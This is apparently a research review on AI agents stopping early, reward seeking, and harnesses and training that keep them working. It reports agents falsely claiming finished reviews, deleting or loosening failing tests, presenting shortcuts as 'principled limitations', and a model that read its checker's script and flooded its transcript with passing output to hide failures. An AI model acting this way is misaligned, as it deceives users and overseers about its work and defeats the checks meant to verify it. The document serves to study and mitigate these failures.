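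Catering to a grader does not by itself explain stopping. Suppose a finished job scores 1, an honest report that 12 files are ready scores 0.3, and a false claim to have finished scores 0 if the grader inspects the files and 1 if it reads only the final message. If the grader inspects the files with probability c, the false claim scores 1 − c on average, which is more than the honest report scores whenever c is below 70%. But finishing the job scores 1 whatever c is, so an agent that maximised its score would finish unless continuing could lower its score, for example through a length penalty or a risk of failing on the later files. The grader view better explains why an agent might hide unfinished work than why it left the work unfinished.

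### Reward seeking and reward hacking

Fu first thought of this as reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. A coding agent might rewrite a test so that it always passes, or write the expected answers into the program. Fu's agents did neither, and their tests were genuine but too easy, so a monitor looking for cheating would not flag them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the broader tendency reward seeking, and defines it as the extent to which a model internally represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader favours. A model can hack without seeking reward, for example by learning to skip difficult tests without representing a grader, and a model can also seek reward without exploiting any loophole.

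Reward seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the user behave identically when both want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

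gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of that style when the grader opposes it).

Setting the grader against another party matters. If the documents mentioned only the grader's taste, a helpful model might infer that users shared it.

The team applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during reinforcement learning. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

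Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing its coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents said the grader rewards task completion | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
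| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in the training run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The evidence comes from that one run and mostly from short tasks, and the increase in this dependence was smaller and less consistent on the test of ordinary agentic coding.

The experiment also did not measure early stopping. In the promise test, believing that the grader rewarded completion made the late checkpoint more likely to finish the task. Reward seeking should produce early stops only when a model expects a shallow check. The same method could test this by teaching one copy of a model that graders inspect every file and another that they read only the final message, then giving both the 40-file job.

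Fu argues that a model must first sense that someone may be evaluating it, but the figures Fu cites give this limited support. In one OpenAI training run, the share of tests on which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% for alignment tests but stayed at zero for capability tests. In representative real conversations, GPT-5 believed it might be under evaluation about 10% of the time, and GPT-5.1 about 4%. If those figures are right, most ordinary stops do not follow from explicit reasoning about a test, though a model could still act on a guess it never writes down.

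### Graders in the training of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) offers evidence that the model makes both stated and unstated guesses about graders. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch.

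In one early episode, the model was asked to add a post to a small business's scheduling tool. The task didn't mention grading, but the model listed what "the grader probably checks" and used the list to decide what to write. Anthropic writes that such cases imply the model, at that stage, prioritised "the appearance of task success over actual task success". Anthropic saw no clear instances of the finished model reasoning this openly about a grader.

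Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In around 5% of sampled episodes, these descriptions suggested that the model was representing a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned. A classifier labeled 0.5% of all sampled episodes as gaming the grader. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates. The figures also cover training as a whole, so they may not describe the released model.

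Some causal evidence comes from Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. They do not report whether the model also stopped at a different point.

The example closest to stopping comes from Opus 4.8's use inside Anthropic. To keep the agent from quitting too soon, a harness had a second model read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and send the agent back to work if it found failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script that was sending it back and decided that the failures did not reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and generated enough passing output to push the earlier failures out of the checker's view. This was reward hacking by a model that had read its grader's script, whereas Fu's agents had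 to guess what their grader checked. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

### Short tests and long sessions

Opus 4.8 did very well on Anthropic's tests of diligence:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported misleading figures from code that mishandled bad data | 0% | No earlier Claude model scored 0% |
| Left important failures out of a summary of a coding session | 3.7% | Mythos Preview: 27.6% |
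| Gave a wrong answer after failing to trace misleading code | 0% | Opus 4.7: 25% |

The model also scored almost perfectly on two tests of overconfidence about unfamiliar command-line tools. But Anthropic warns that all these tests are relatively simple "toy" evaluations with short contexts, and that the failures are most likely in long contexts. In the summary test, the model described a session that Anthropic had written, so it never had to decide whether its own work was complete.

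Opus 4.8 did less well in longer sessions. Anthropic published five examples, drawn from about 5,600 internal sessions, in which it fell short of a competent researcher. In one, a user asked it to watch a group of proposed code changes and fix any failing checks until all were ready to merge. It repeatedly reported that it was watching them when its helper agent had exited, was reading the wrong data, or had never started. The user kept finding the failures first. After the second correction, the model wrote itself a rule about monitoring and then broke it several times. More than a thousand messages later, the user asked whether it was really watching, and it admitted it was not.

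The reports would have satisfied a grader that read only status messages, but the model gave a simpler explanation. It said it had assumed the helper was still running because it had started it.

In a second example, from a three-day session, the user wanted the model to run a scan and then check the arithmetic in the billing record that the scan produced. Opus 4.8 listed the billing record among its outstanding tasks. After working through expired credentials and several other faults, it reported that the scan had completed successfully and asked if the user needed anything else. It had not looked at the billing record. This is a partial handback in which a milestone replaced the goal, much as a passing test does in Fu's account. The model could equally have lost track of the record, which it had last mentioned more than 100 messages earlier.

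The most suggestive report is second-hand and comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which had access to internal staff discussions when Anthropic asked it to review a draft of the alignment assessment. Its review mentions a pattern, prominent inside the company, of Opus 4.8 stopping early and presenting the stop as a "principled limitation", and says interpretability work suggested the model was aware of taking a shortcut. If so, some of the hesitation that pilot users reported was not caution. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, but its system card does not include the interpretability evidence. The review also notes that none of the evaluations specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training.

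### Stopping on a passing test

Several benchmarks from outside Anthropic show agents stopping once their work passes their own checks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed coding attempts. Agents ran tests in 99.7% of them, and in 61.3% the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to a program in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the benchmark's hidden tests, slightly more than the 50.4% for all stages.

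In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models chains of 5 to 15 coding requests, with two to four hours for each request. They found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations.

An agent might stop early because it guesses that the grader is shallow, or because it sincerely misjudges its work. Some evidence favours misjudgement. In 85% of the failed attempts in *BOBA*, the agent ran the project's existing test suite, so most agents did more than write themselves an easy test. *FeatureArc* found that even when agents wrote tests for every stated criterion, the tests missed things the specification required.

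Stopping on a passing test may also do little harm. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing self-test in 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B. In 52% of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that contained the hidden tests, and the patch still failed in 28% of those runs. With one harness, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so with a faulty patch, but only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one.

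Visible checks change what agents build. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a software library. When they could run the scoring tests as they worked, they put what the tests checked into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. When they couldn't run the tests, they built too little of the library. The work was incomplete in both cases, so access to the tests cannot be the only reason.

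### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) directly compares what agents report with what they did. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five file-review jobs, including vetting a set of mathematical proofs and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own harnesses and four open models ran in Claude Code, for a total of 1,140 runs. Each job's files fit within every model's context window, so lack of room cannot explain skipped files.

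A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it reached the agent's context. Even by this generous standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in only 19.6% did it admit the gap. The table shows the share of all runs for four of the agents.

| Agent | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a full review falsely |
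|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 agents | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

Grok 4.6's result is surprising because it completed every document task in *SkillHorizon*. An agent can evidently work through hundreds of countable pages and still skip files when asked to review them. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more open about incomplete reviews than the weaker ones.

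Each job also contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted that they had not reviewed everything missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. The misses came mainly from unread code, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not.

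These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and intricate partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Some skipped files may reflect a reasonable decision to search selectively, though that would not excuse claiming to have read everything.

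Smyth and colleagues suggest two causes but test neither. Graders may have been unable to tell finished work from a convincing report, so training rewarded the report and penalised honest admissions of unfinished work. Or training tasks may have been easy enough that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have rewarded claiming the work differently from doing it, and agents would make false claims only on harder jobs. Only the first cause involves a grader that accepted a false report, and neither requires the agent to reason about a grader while it works.

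The first has some support from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by o3 to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Either this training did not generalize to tedious but possible work, or poor grading was not the main cause.

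### False completion claims and the reason for stopping

Agents also make false claims in ordinary use, outside benchmark tasks designed to be difficult. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. They separately studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated success.

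One agent reported that its fix ensured certain database tables would exist, but its code discarded every command that would have created them, because each began with a comment. The agent had made a real change but misjudged its effect, so the claim may have been an honest mistake. Serious cases are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions.

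Training could plausibly reward such claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that model judges treat confident closing language as evidence that an agent succeeded. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to imitate the output of software tools and learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from a judge rose, but its accuracy did not.

The link with effort is less clear. Smyth and colleagues argue that agents substitute claims for work when the work becomes difficult or tedious, but *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found more false claims on easier tasks, where agents declared success after little exploration.

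Together, these studies are good evidence that agents' final reports are unreliable, and moderate evidence that poor grading contributes. They are weaker evidence about why the agents stopped. An agent might stop because of a length penalty, a chat habit or a mistaken belief that it had finished, and then end with the confident summary it was trained to write. About a third of the clear claims of completion in *BABA-Bench* were false, although giving agents a working route removed most of the failures there.

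Agents sometimes stop at a point that no plausible grader would accept. Fei and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.7-Max had to carry out a whole research project. After four passes and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis but no code. It then announced that it was stopping and ended with "Ready for your next instruction". The run scored zero. The closing words fit a habit learned from chat much better than an attempt, however misjudged, to satisfy a grader.

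## Whether agents finish when software makes them continue

Qwen3.7-Max's research run ended after 65 seconds because nothing replied to its closing line, "Ready for your next instruction". A harness can send that reply automatically, and many now do. Making an agent continue this way also tests rival explanations for why it stopped. If an agent that stopped after 12 of 40 files finishes all 40 when the harness makes it continue, it didn't stop because it lacked the ability.

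A failure is harder to interpret, because an agent that keeps going and still fails may be unable to do the task, or it may have damaged its work earlier or spent the extra time on the wrong things.

Even when an agent finishes, the result needs careful interpretation, because the software usually does more than keep the agent from stopping. A message such as "28 files still use the old name" may give the agent new information. A restart empties its context window, and a second model that checks the work adds its own judgement. The one-word "continue" that gets Claude Fable 5 working again is close to a pure test of making an agent continue, although even that word implies that work remains.

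### Ways to keep an agent working

The crudest method is to restart the agent each time it stops. The developer Geoffrey Huntley described this method in mid-2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons* who stays cheerful however often he fails. *Ralph Wiggum Loop*, a set of notes on the technique, gives the whole program as one line of shell script that feeds a file of instructions to a coding agent, waits for the agent to exit, and repeats forever.

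Each pass of the loop starts with an empty context window, as in the context resets that Anthropic used with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so progress has to be saved in the project's files. Future AGI, a company that writes about agent software, describes the method as a bet that a short, clean run works better than a long, cluttered one. The original loop has no exit condition, but the version in DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* runs until an outside check, such as a test, passes.

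A stop hook keeps the same agent going. A hook is a developer's own script that the harness runs at a set moment, and a stop hook runs when the agent is about to end its turn. In Claude Code, according to the independent guide claudefa.st, the script can return "block" with a reason, and Claude then continues. For the 40-file job, a stop hook could work like this:

```
blocks = 0

each time the agent tries to end its turn:
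    remaining = files that still contain the old function name
    if remaining is empty:
        let the turn end
    else if blocks == 10:
        let the turn end and warn the user
    else:
        blocks = blocks + 1
        refuse, and send the agent the list of remaining files
```

Without the limit of ten, a check that can never pass would keep the agent running forever. Anthropic gives hook scripts a flag that shows whether the agent is already continuing because of an earlier block, and tells developers to check this flag so that Claude Code does not run indefinitely.

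The same kind of script can enforce a to-do list by preventing the turn from ending while any item is open. How well this works depends on who maintains the list. If the agent leaves out the last 28 files when it writes the list, or ticks items it has not done, the script will let the turn end with work unfinished.

Goal mode builds the loop into the product. OpenAI added it to Codex's command-line version on April 30, 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes it as the company's own version of the Ralph loop. It works in four steps:

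1. The user sets a goal. The text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, as OpenAI's *Prompting* explains.
2. Codex works until its turn would normally end.
3. If the goal is still open, the harness adds a prompt telling the model to continue, and another turn begins.
4. The loop ends when Codex judges the goal complete, when something outside its control blocks the work, or when it has used up its token budget. The user can also pause or clear the goal.

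*Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) lists "budget limited" as a separate state from "achieved" and "unmet". A goal that runs out of budget ends with a summary, so the user still gets unfinished work, but the harness has labelled it correctly.

Some implementations also include the number of tokens used and remaining in every continuation prompt. Anthropic found that such countdowns were the most common trigger for Fable 5's offers to stop, so with some models a loop meant to prevent early stopping could encourage it.

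### Who decides that the work is done

In Codex's goal mode, the model that does the work also judges whether it is finished. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is confident that it has met the stopping condition. Goal mode therefore helps more when an agent promises a next step and then ends its turn, knowing that work remains, than when it wrongly believes it has finished. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, writes that an audit before completion keeps Codex from declaring the task complete after converting 30 of 47 components, but Codex carries out the audit itself.

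In Claude Code's goal command, a second model decides whether the agent continues. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that this small, fast model checks the user's condition after each turn and starts another turn if it is not met. The model can also judge the condition impossible and clear the goal, which prevents some endless loops.

How much a second model helps depends on what it can see. A forum post, *The /goal command turns Claude Code into a worker + evaluator loop*, points out that Claude Code's evaluator reads only the transcript and cannot run commands or open files. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes a judge in the company's Hermes agent that considers only the agent's last response. A verifier agent inspects the work with its own tools. The one in Nuko Nova Dynamics' plugin *Completion evaluator* starts with a fresh context, runs the tests,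 reads the files and returns "complete", "incomplete" or "unverifiable".

| Software | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Codex goal mode | The working model | Its own view of the work |
| Claude Code goal command | A separate small model | The transcript |
| Hermes | A separate small model | The agent's last response |
| Nuko Nova Dynamics | A verifier agent | The transcript, the files and its own test runs |

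Suppose the agent has edited 12 files and writes "All 40 files now use the new name". Hermes's judge has no evidence against this claim. Claude Code's evaluator could find only 12 edits in the transcript, and the verifier agent could search the project and find the other 28 files. In the plugin, however, a verdict of "unverifiable" returns the decision to the working agent.

### Taking away the option to stop

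OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) asked agents to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often ended their runs early, either claiming to have finished or reporting a problem they could not solve. The researchers then built a second version of the agent that could not end the run before the time limit and told the model to work in small steps. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, and o3-mini's rose from 2.6% to 8.5%. The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had rarely stopped early, fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

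Some of the work that o1 and o3-mini had left undone was therefore within their ability. But the prompt changed along with the option to stop, and Claude's lower score suggests that the new prompt did not suit every model. Removing the option to stop nearly doubled o1's score, but even after hours of forced work it earned only about a quarter of the marks.

The Ralph loop gave a similar result in 2026, when the developers of a more elaborate harness compared five designs on eight long tasks. The tasks included building a game, rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language, and reproducing research papers. Each harness ran with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6:

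- A single session ended when the agent decided it had finished.
- A Ralph loop started new sessions, each told to compare the project with the original request and close the gap.
- A third design wrote a fixed list of work first, then ran sessions that ticked off the items.
- A fourth planned one milestone at a time and had an independent tester approve each one.
- The developers' own harness added a model that could change the plan, create new workers and testers, and decide when to stop.

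The Ralph loop beat the single session on every task. A fresh copy of the same model, given the same request, found and closed gaps that the first copy had left when it reported that it was finished. This is good evidence that many of the first sessions stopped too early. The developers' harness had the best average rank and won five tasks to the loop's three, at less than half the cost per task. The developers had an interest in their harness doing well, but not in the simple loop doing well.

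The fixed list did worse than the plain loop on all six tasks taken from outside benchmarks. The developers blame a plan written before the agent had learned anything about the project, and items that workers had wrongly marked as done. This is evidence against using to-do lists to prevent early stopping, at least when the agent marks its own items as done.

The loop also did not finish the hardest work. On the Git task, the score rose from 0.16 after the first session to 0.27 after the 36th, with plateaus and setbacks. The first agent could have done more, but 35 more sessions still left the project far from complete. The loop used far more computing than the single session, so part of its advantage came from extra attempts.

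### Early exits in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

Making an agent continue can only help runs that end because the agent stops. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, measured how often runs end this way. They gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or advising on a company takeover. A hidden program scored each result from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and 0.95 or more counted as success.

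Of the 660 unsuccessful runs that the researchers sorted by how they ended, 518 (79%) ran out of time while the agent was still working. The agent stopped by itself in 124 (19%), and faults in the harness ended the other 3%. In *SkillHorizon*, by contrast, about nine in ten failed runs ended with a final answer. The limits explain part of the difference, since *SkillHorizon* allowed agents a generous number of tool calls and the terminal benchmark set a short time limit.

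The researchers separately examined what they call false finishes, in which an agent stops with a score of at least 0.75 but has not satisfied the hidden checks. They found 14, about one in nine of the early exits. Seven different models each produced one on the same legal task, all ending with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They most likely stopped at nearly the same point because nothing visible in the task showed what was missing. Telling those agents to continue might have led them to look again, but they would have had to work out for themselves what to look for.

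Most early exits came much sooner. Kimi K2.6's early exits scored 0.11 on average, so it left almost all of the work undone. Li and colleagues did not resume any of these runs, so they don't show whether the agents could have gone further.

### A harness that rejects false claims

The second version of the benchmark, published in October 2026, comes much closer to a direct test. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 tasks, with three hours for each task. When an agent claimed to have finished, the harness checked the work with the hidden program. If the work failed, the run resumed.

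Agents claimed to have finished early and often. GPT-6 Astra made its first claim after a median of 7 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol after a median of 8. In runs that never succeeded, they averaged 24 and 17 claims, respectively, and MiniMax M3 averaged 58. Grok 4.6, the most persistent model in *SkillHorizon*, was among four that often took between one and a half and two and a half hours to make their first claim. Some of that delay came from slow steps, since another of the four, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, took 141 seconds per step.

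Across all the models, 92% of completion claims came in runs that never passed, so at least 92% of the claims were false. Because a single stuck agent can make dozens of false claims, the share of runs that ended with one may be different.

Continuing helped in many runs. The average score rose from 0.29 at 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. Of 693 runs that the researchers compared over time, 267 gained more than 0.05 after the first half hour, and 60 that had not yet succeeded later did. Of all successes, 42% came after the first hour.

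These figures partly reflect the effect of forced continuation but do not isolate it, because an agent that works steadily for two hours and then succeeds did not need to be forced. GPT-6 Astra is the most suggestive case, since its median success took 24 minutes and its median first claim came after only 7. But the 7-minute median includes failed runs, so some of its successes may have followed a correct first claim.

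Comparing the two versions of the benchmark gives a rougher estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 7 of 46 tasks in July and, after one task was added, on 14 of 47 in October. In October, it had twice as long, the harness sent it back to work after false claims, and the researchers had repaired faults in some of the tasks. Any of these changes could have produced much of the gain.

However, only 192 of the 1,145 runs (16.8%) succeeded, even though the harness rejected every false claim to have finished. About 800 runs used the full three hours and still failed. For most of these models on most of these tasks, the main obstacle was that the task was too hard or needed more time. The agents' early claims to have finished were a secondary problem.

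### GPT-5.6 Sol under two harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of full success on the *SkillHorizon* finance tasks rose from 18% to 84% when it ran under Codex. The limits on tool calls were the same, and no Codex run used up its allowance, so the extra successes did not come from extra calls. The increase may be weaker evidence that a harness can make an agent finish than its size suggests.

But we can learn little about forced continuation from this experiment, because Liu and colleagues changed the tools and context management, not the agent's freedom to stop. Only the standard harness asked the agent whether it was sure before accepting a final answer.

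GPT-5.6 Sol also did not quit finance tasks the way it quit document tasks. In the main evaluation, it completed between 86% and 94% of the goals at every task size, but its full-success rate fell from 67% on the smallest tasks to zero on the largest. Full success also required the agent to close the accounts for every stage, review the release and publish it. Much of the improvement with Codex probably came from meeting those last requirements or using the tools correctly. An agent that does nine-tenths of the work but fails a final check needs a different remedy from one that stops after 11 of 81 pages.

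The confirmation question is a weak form of forced continuation. It required the agent to confirm that it wanted to end the run, but didn't include whether any work remained. The agent that had finished 11 pages confirmed immediately. A stop hook that returned "70 pages remain" would have been a much stronger test of the same agent.

### What goes wrong in a loop

The most expensive problem is that the agent may be unable to finish. In the October benchmark, 83% to 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 per solved task and $664 per unsolved task. Costs also rise during a run because the harness sends the growing history back to the model at every step. The third hour took 51% of the money and produced 21% of the successes, and each success in that hour cost about eight times as much as one in the first. Li and colleagues ignored the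 discounts that providers give for text they have already processed, so the true ratio is lower.

A loop can also keep running because nobody has defined when it should end. In a joint project with OpenAI, the security company Trail of Bits used Codex's goal mode to search well-known open-source programs for bugs. The company's *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) names "find bugs in [X]" as one of the worst goals its staff wrote. The model could not tell when it was done, so it kept running and reported bugs with no practical effect.

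Trail of Bits also had the opposite problem. Codex sometimes returned "no bugs found", so the company treats that answer as an intermediate result and writes an instruction to persist into the goal. This makes sense when the searchers have good reason to expect a bug. But an agent that may not stop until it finds one has an incentive to present something harmless as a bug. In its work on the Rust compiler, the company had two different models judge every candidate, and a person checked those that passed.

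Extra work can make a good result worse. In the October benchmark, 65 runs finished more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin a position or overwrite a correct answer. In ordinary coding, an agent made to continue after it has finished may rewrite code that already works. Saving a copy at each checkpoint limits the damage if someone can tell which copy was best.

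The check can also fail. If a second model acts as judge and wrongly accepts unfinished work 10% of the time, independently at each check, an agent that keeps submitting the same unfinished job has a 65% chance of getting it accepted within ten checks. The chance rises to 92% within 24 checks, the average number in GPT-6 Astra's failed runs. A real judge's mistakes will not be independent, and repetition won't help the agent if the judge always rejects the work for the same good reason. Still, every extra check is another chance for an error, so a loop with an unreliable judge may only delay the false completion claim.

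Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the work. If a hook makes an agent continue until the tests pass, the agent can stop after deleting the failing test or loosening it until it accepts the faulty code. The search for the old function name in the 40-file job has the same weakness, because deleting the lines that call the function would also empty the list. Claude Opus 4.8 did something close to this inside Anthropic when it flooded its transcript with passing results so that the checker could no longer see the failures. Forcing agents to continue may make such behaviour more likely, since an agent that cannot finish the job and is not allowed to stop has few other ways to end the run.

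Before a run starts, Trail of Bits now asks Codex to look for lazy ways of meeting the goal and then rewrite the goal to exclude them. It also found that Codex tended to skip parts of a program even when told to read all of it, so its engineers built a tool, aicov, that records which lines the agent has opened. The record does not rely on the agent's own account, but it cannot show whether the agent understood the lines. When the engineers put high coverage and bug-finding into the same goal, Codex pursued coverage and found fewer bugs. They had better results from giving each agent one part of the program and a single aim.

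## Whether long-horizon reinforcement learning removes the habit

A harness that sends an agent back to work corrects early stopping without changing the model. Developers also try to train the habit away with reinforcement learning on tasks that take dozens or hundreds of passes through the agent loop.

In classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually ends an episode when the agent reaches its goal, fails or runs out of steps. A language model usually ends its own episodes, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, so training also shapes when it stops.

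Suppose a grader tests all 40 files in the renaming job. An agent that stops at file 12 fails most of the tests, while one that hits an error at file 13, repairs it and reaches file 40 passes them all. Training on many such episodes makes the model more likely to continue after an error, but only if the reward favours finishing, and some reward designs favour stopping.

### When stopping scores better than finishing

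Suppose the agent has finished 12 files and needs 200 more steps for the rest. It has an 80% chance of succeeding, which would earn a reward of 1, and it earns nothing if it fails. Many reinforcement-learning methods discount later rewards, which means multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, carrying on is now worth

0.8 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.8 × 0.134 ≈ 0.11.

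Stopping scores more than carrying on if the grader gives partial credit of 0.2 for the 12 files, but not if unfinished work earns nothing. The table lists two other designs that can favour stopping.

| Reward design | Stop now | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit of 0.2, no discount | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Partial credit of 0.2, discount of 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| All-or-nothing, discount of 0.99 | 0 | 0.11 |
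| All-or-nothing, cost of 0.005 per step | 0 | −0.20 |
| Partial credit of 0.2, but zero for any attempt still running after 100 more steps | 0.20 | 0 |

With the discount and partial credit, continuing earns more reward than stopping only when fewer than about 138 steps remain, so the model would learn to finish short jobs and abandon long ones. It does not need to do this arithmetic, because on long jobs the attempts that stop early score higher on average, and training makes them more common.

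Partial credit does no harm in this example without the discount, and at least some developers do not use one. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train search and tool-using agents with a single reward at the end and no discount (a discount factor of 1). Their method does reduce the final result's influence on earlier decisions, but only once per pass, whereas token-by-token methods reduce it at every token. At 0.99 per token, a decision made 500 tokens before the end would directly receive less than 1% of the result. A second model, the critic, forecasts the reward and can make up the difference, but only if its forecasts are good.

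Limits on the length of an attempt are more common, because long attempts take a lot of compute. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), coding agents train with at most 60 passes and about 65,000 tokens of context, then take their final test with 150 passes and twice the context. An agent has to submit its patch with a separate command, so one still working after the sixtieth pass has submitted nothing. It could learn to submit before the limit, and might keep submitting that early when it has 150 passes. The small maths models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under token caps did keep their answers short after the cap rose.

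A cut-off need not have this effect if the reward reflects how the attempt would probably have ended. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) predict an attempt's final reward from its early part. A coding agent trained this way scored 1.9 percentage points higher than one trained on complete attempts, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens.

### Partial credit without a discount

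*T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes one of the fullest recipes for training an agent on long command-line tasks. The model, also called T1, is a 122-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5. The first training run rewarded only complete solutions, so attempts that met some of a task's requirements scored zero, as did attempts that met none. Many tasks were too hard for the model to finish. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 43.8% to 47.2%, but supervised fine-tuning alone had reached 49.4%.

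Later runs gave credit for each test the agent's work passed:

reward = tests passed / 20.

The divisor is the same for every task, so a long task with many tests can earn more than a short one. If the 40-file job had one test per file, each passed test would add 0.05, so stopping after file 12 would earn 0.6 and finishing would earn 2.0. With no discount and no penalty for steps, the agent never gains by stopping while it can still pass another test.

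The final run started from the fine-tuned model and used 15,000 tasks. The average number of passes per attempt rose from 10.4 to 20.7 and then levelled off. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, and the average score on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* rose from 23.6 to 27.9 out of 100. Since the reward contained no bonus for length, the longer attempts suggest that the model learned to keep working when more work raised its reward. The runs differed in several ways besides the reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from partial credit.

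The same recipe was also biased against long attempts. To save time, the software started more attempts than it needed, kept the first to finish and cancelled the rest, so the model learned nothing from the slowest ones. In one training step that the team measured, the software cancelled 48 of 561 attempts. Many of T1's remaining failures were on tasks that took hundreds of passes or ran out of time.

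### Teaching persistence with longer examples

Reinforcement learning may not be the main source of persistence even in models trained with it. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning papers and reported its run lengths after each stage of training. They tested it on PaperBench, where OpenAI had found in 2025 that most models often ended their runs early.

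| Stage of training | Average passes | Average hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 114.9 | 1.52 | 38.6 |
| Fine-tuning on long example runs | 732.7 | 8.88 | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | – | – | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | – | – | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | – | – | 62.6 |

The examples were thousands of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. These runs were longer than the context window, so the team split each one into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of every piece. Only the last piece of a run showed it ending. A model trained on these pieces would therefore see a lot of continued work and few endings, which could explain why it made more than six times as many passes.

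Reinforcement learning then added 6.7 points, compared with 17.3 from the examples. The team raised the time limit in stages because a full task can take about 12 hours. A judge model scored whatever code existed when time ran out, so unfinished work could still earn credit.

The run lengths reflect both the model's own choices and the team's harness, which blocked the tool for ending the task at an early stage. Reinforcement learning produced smaller gains on other kinds of work, such as a rise from 60.8% to 62.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

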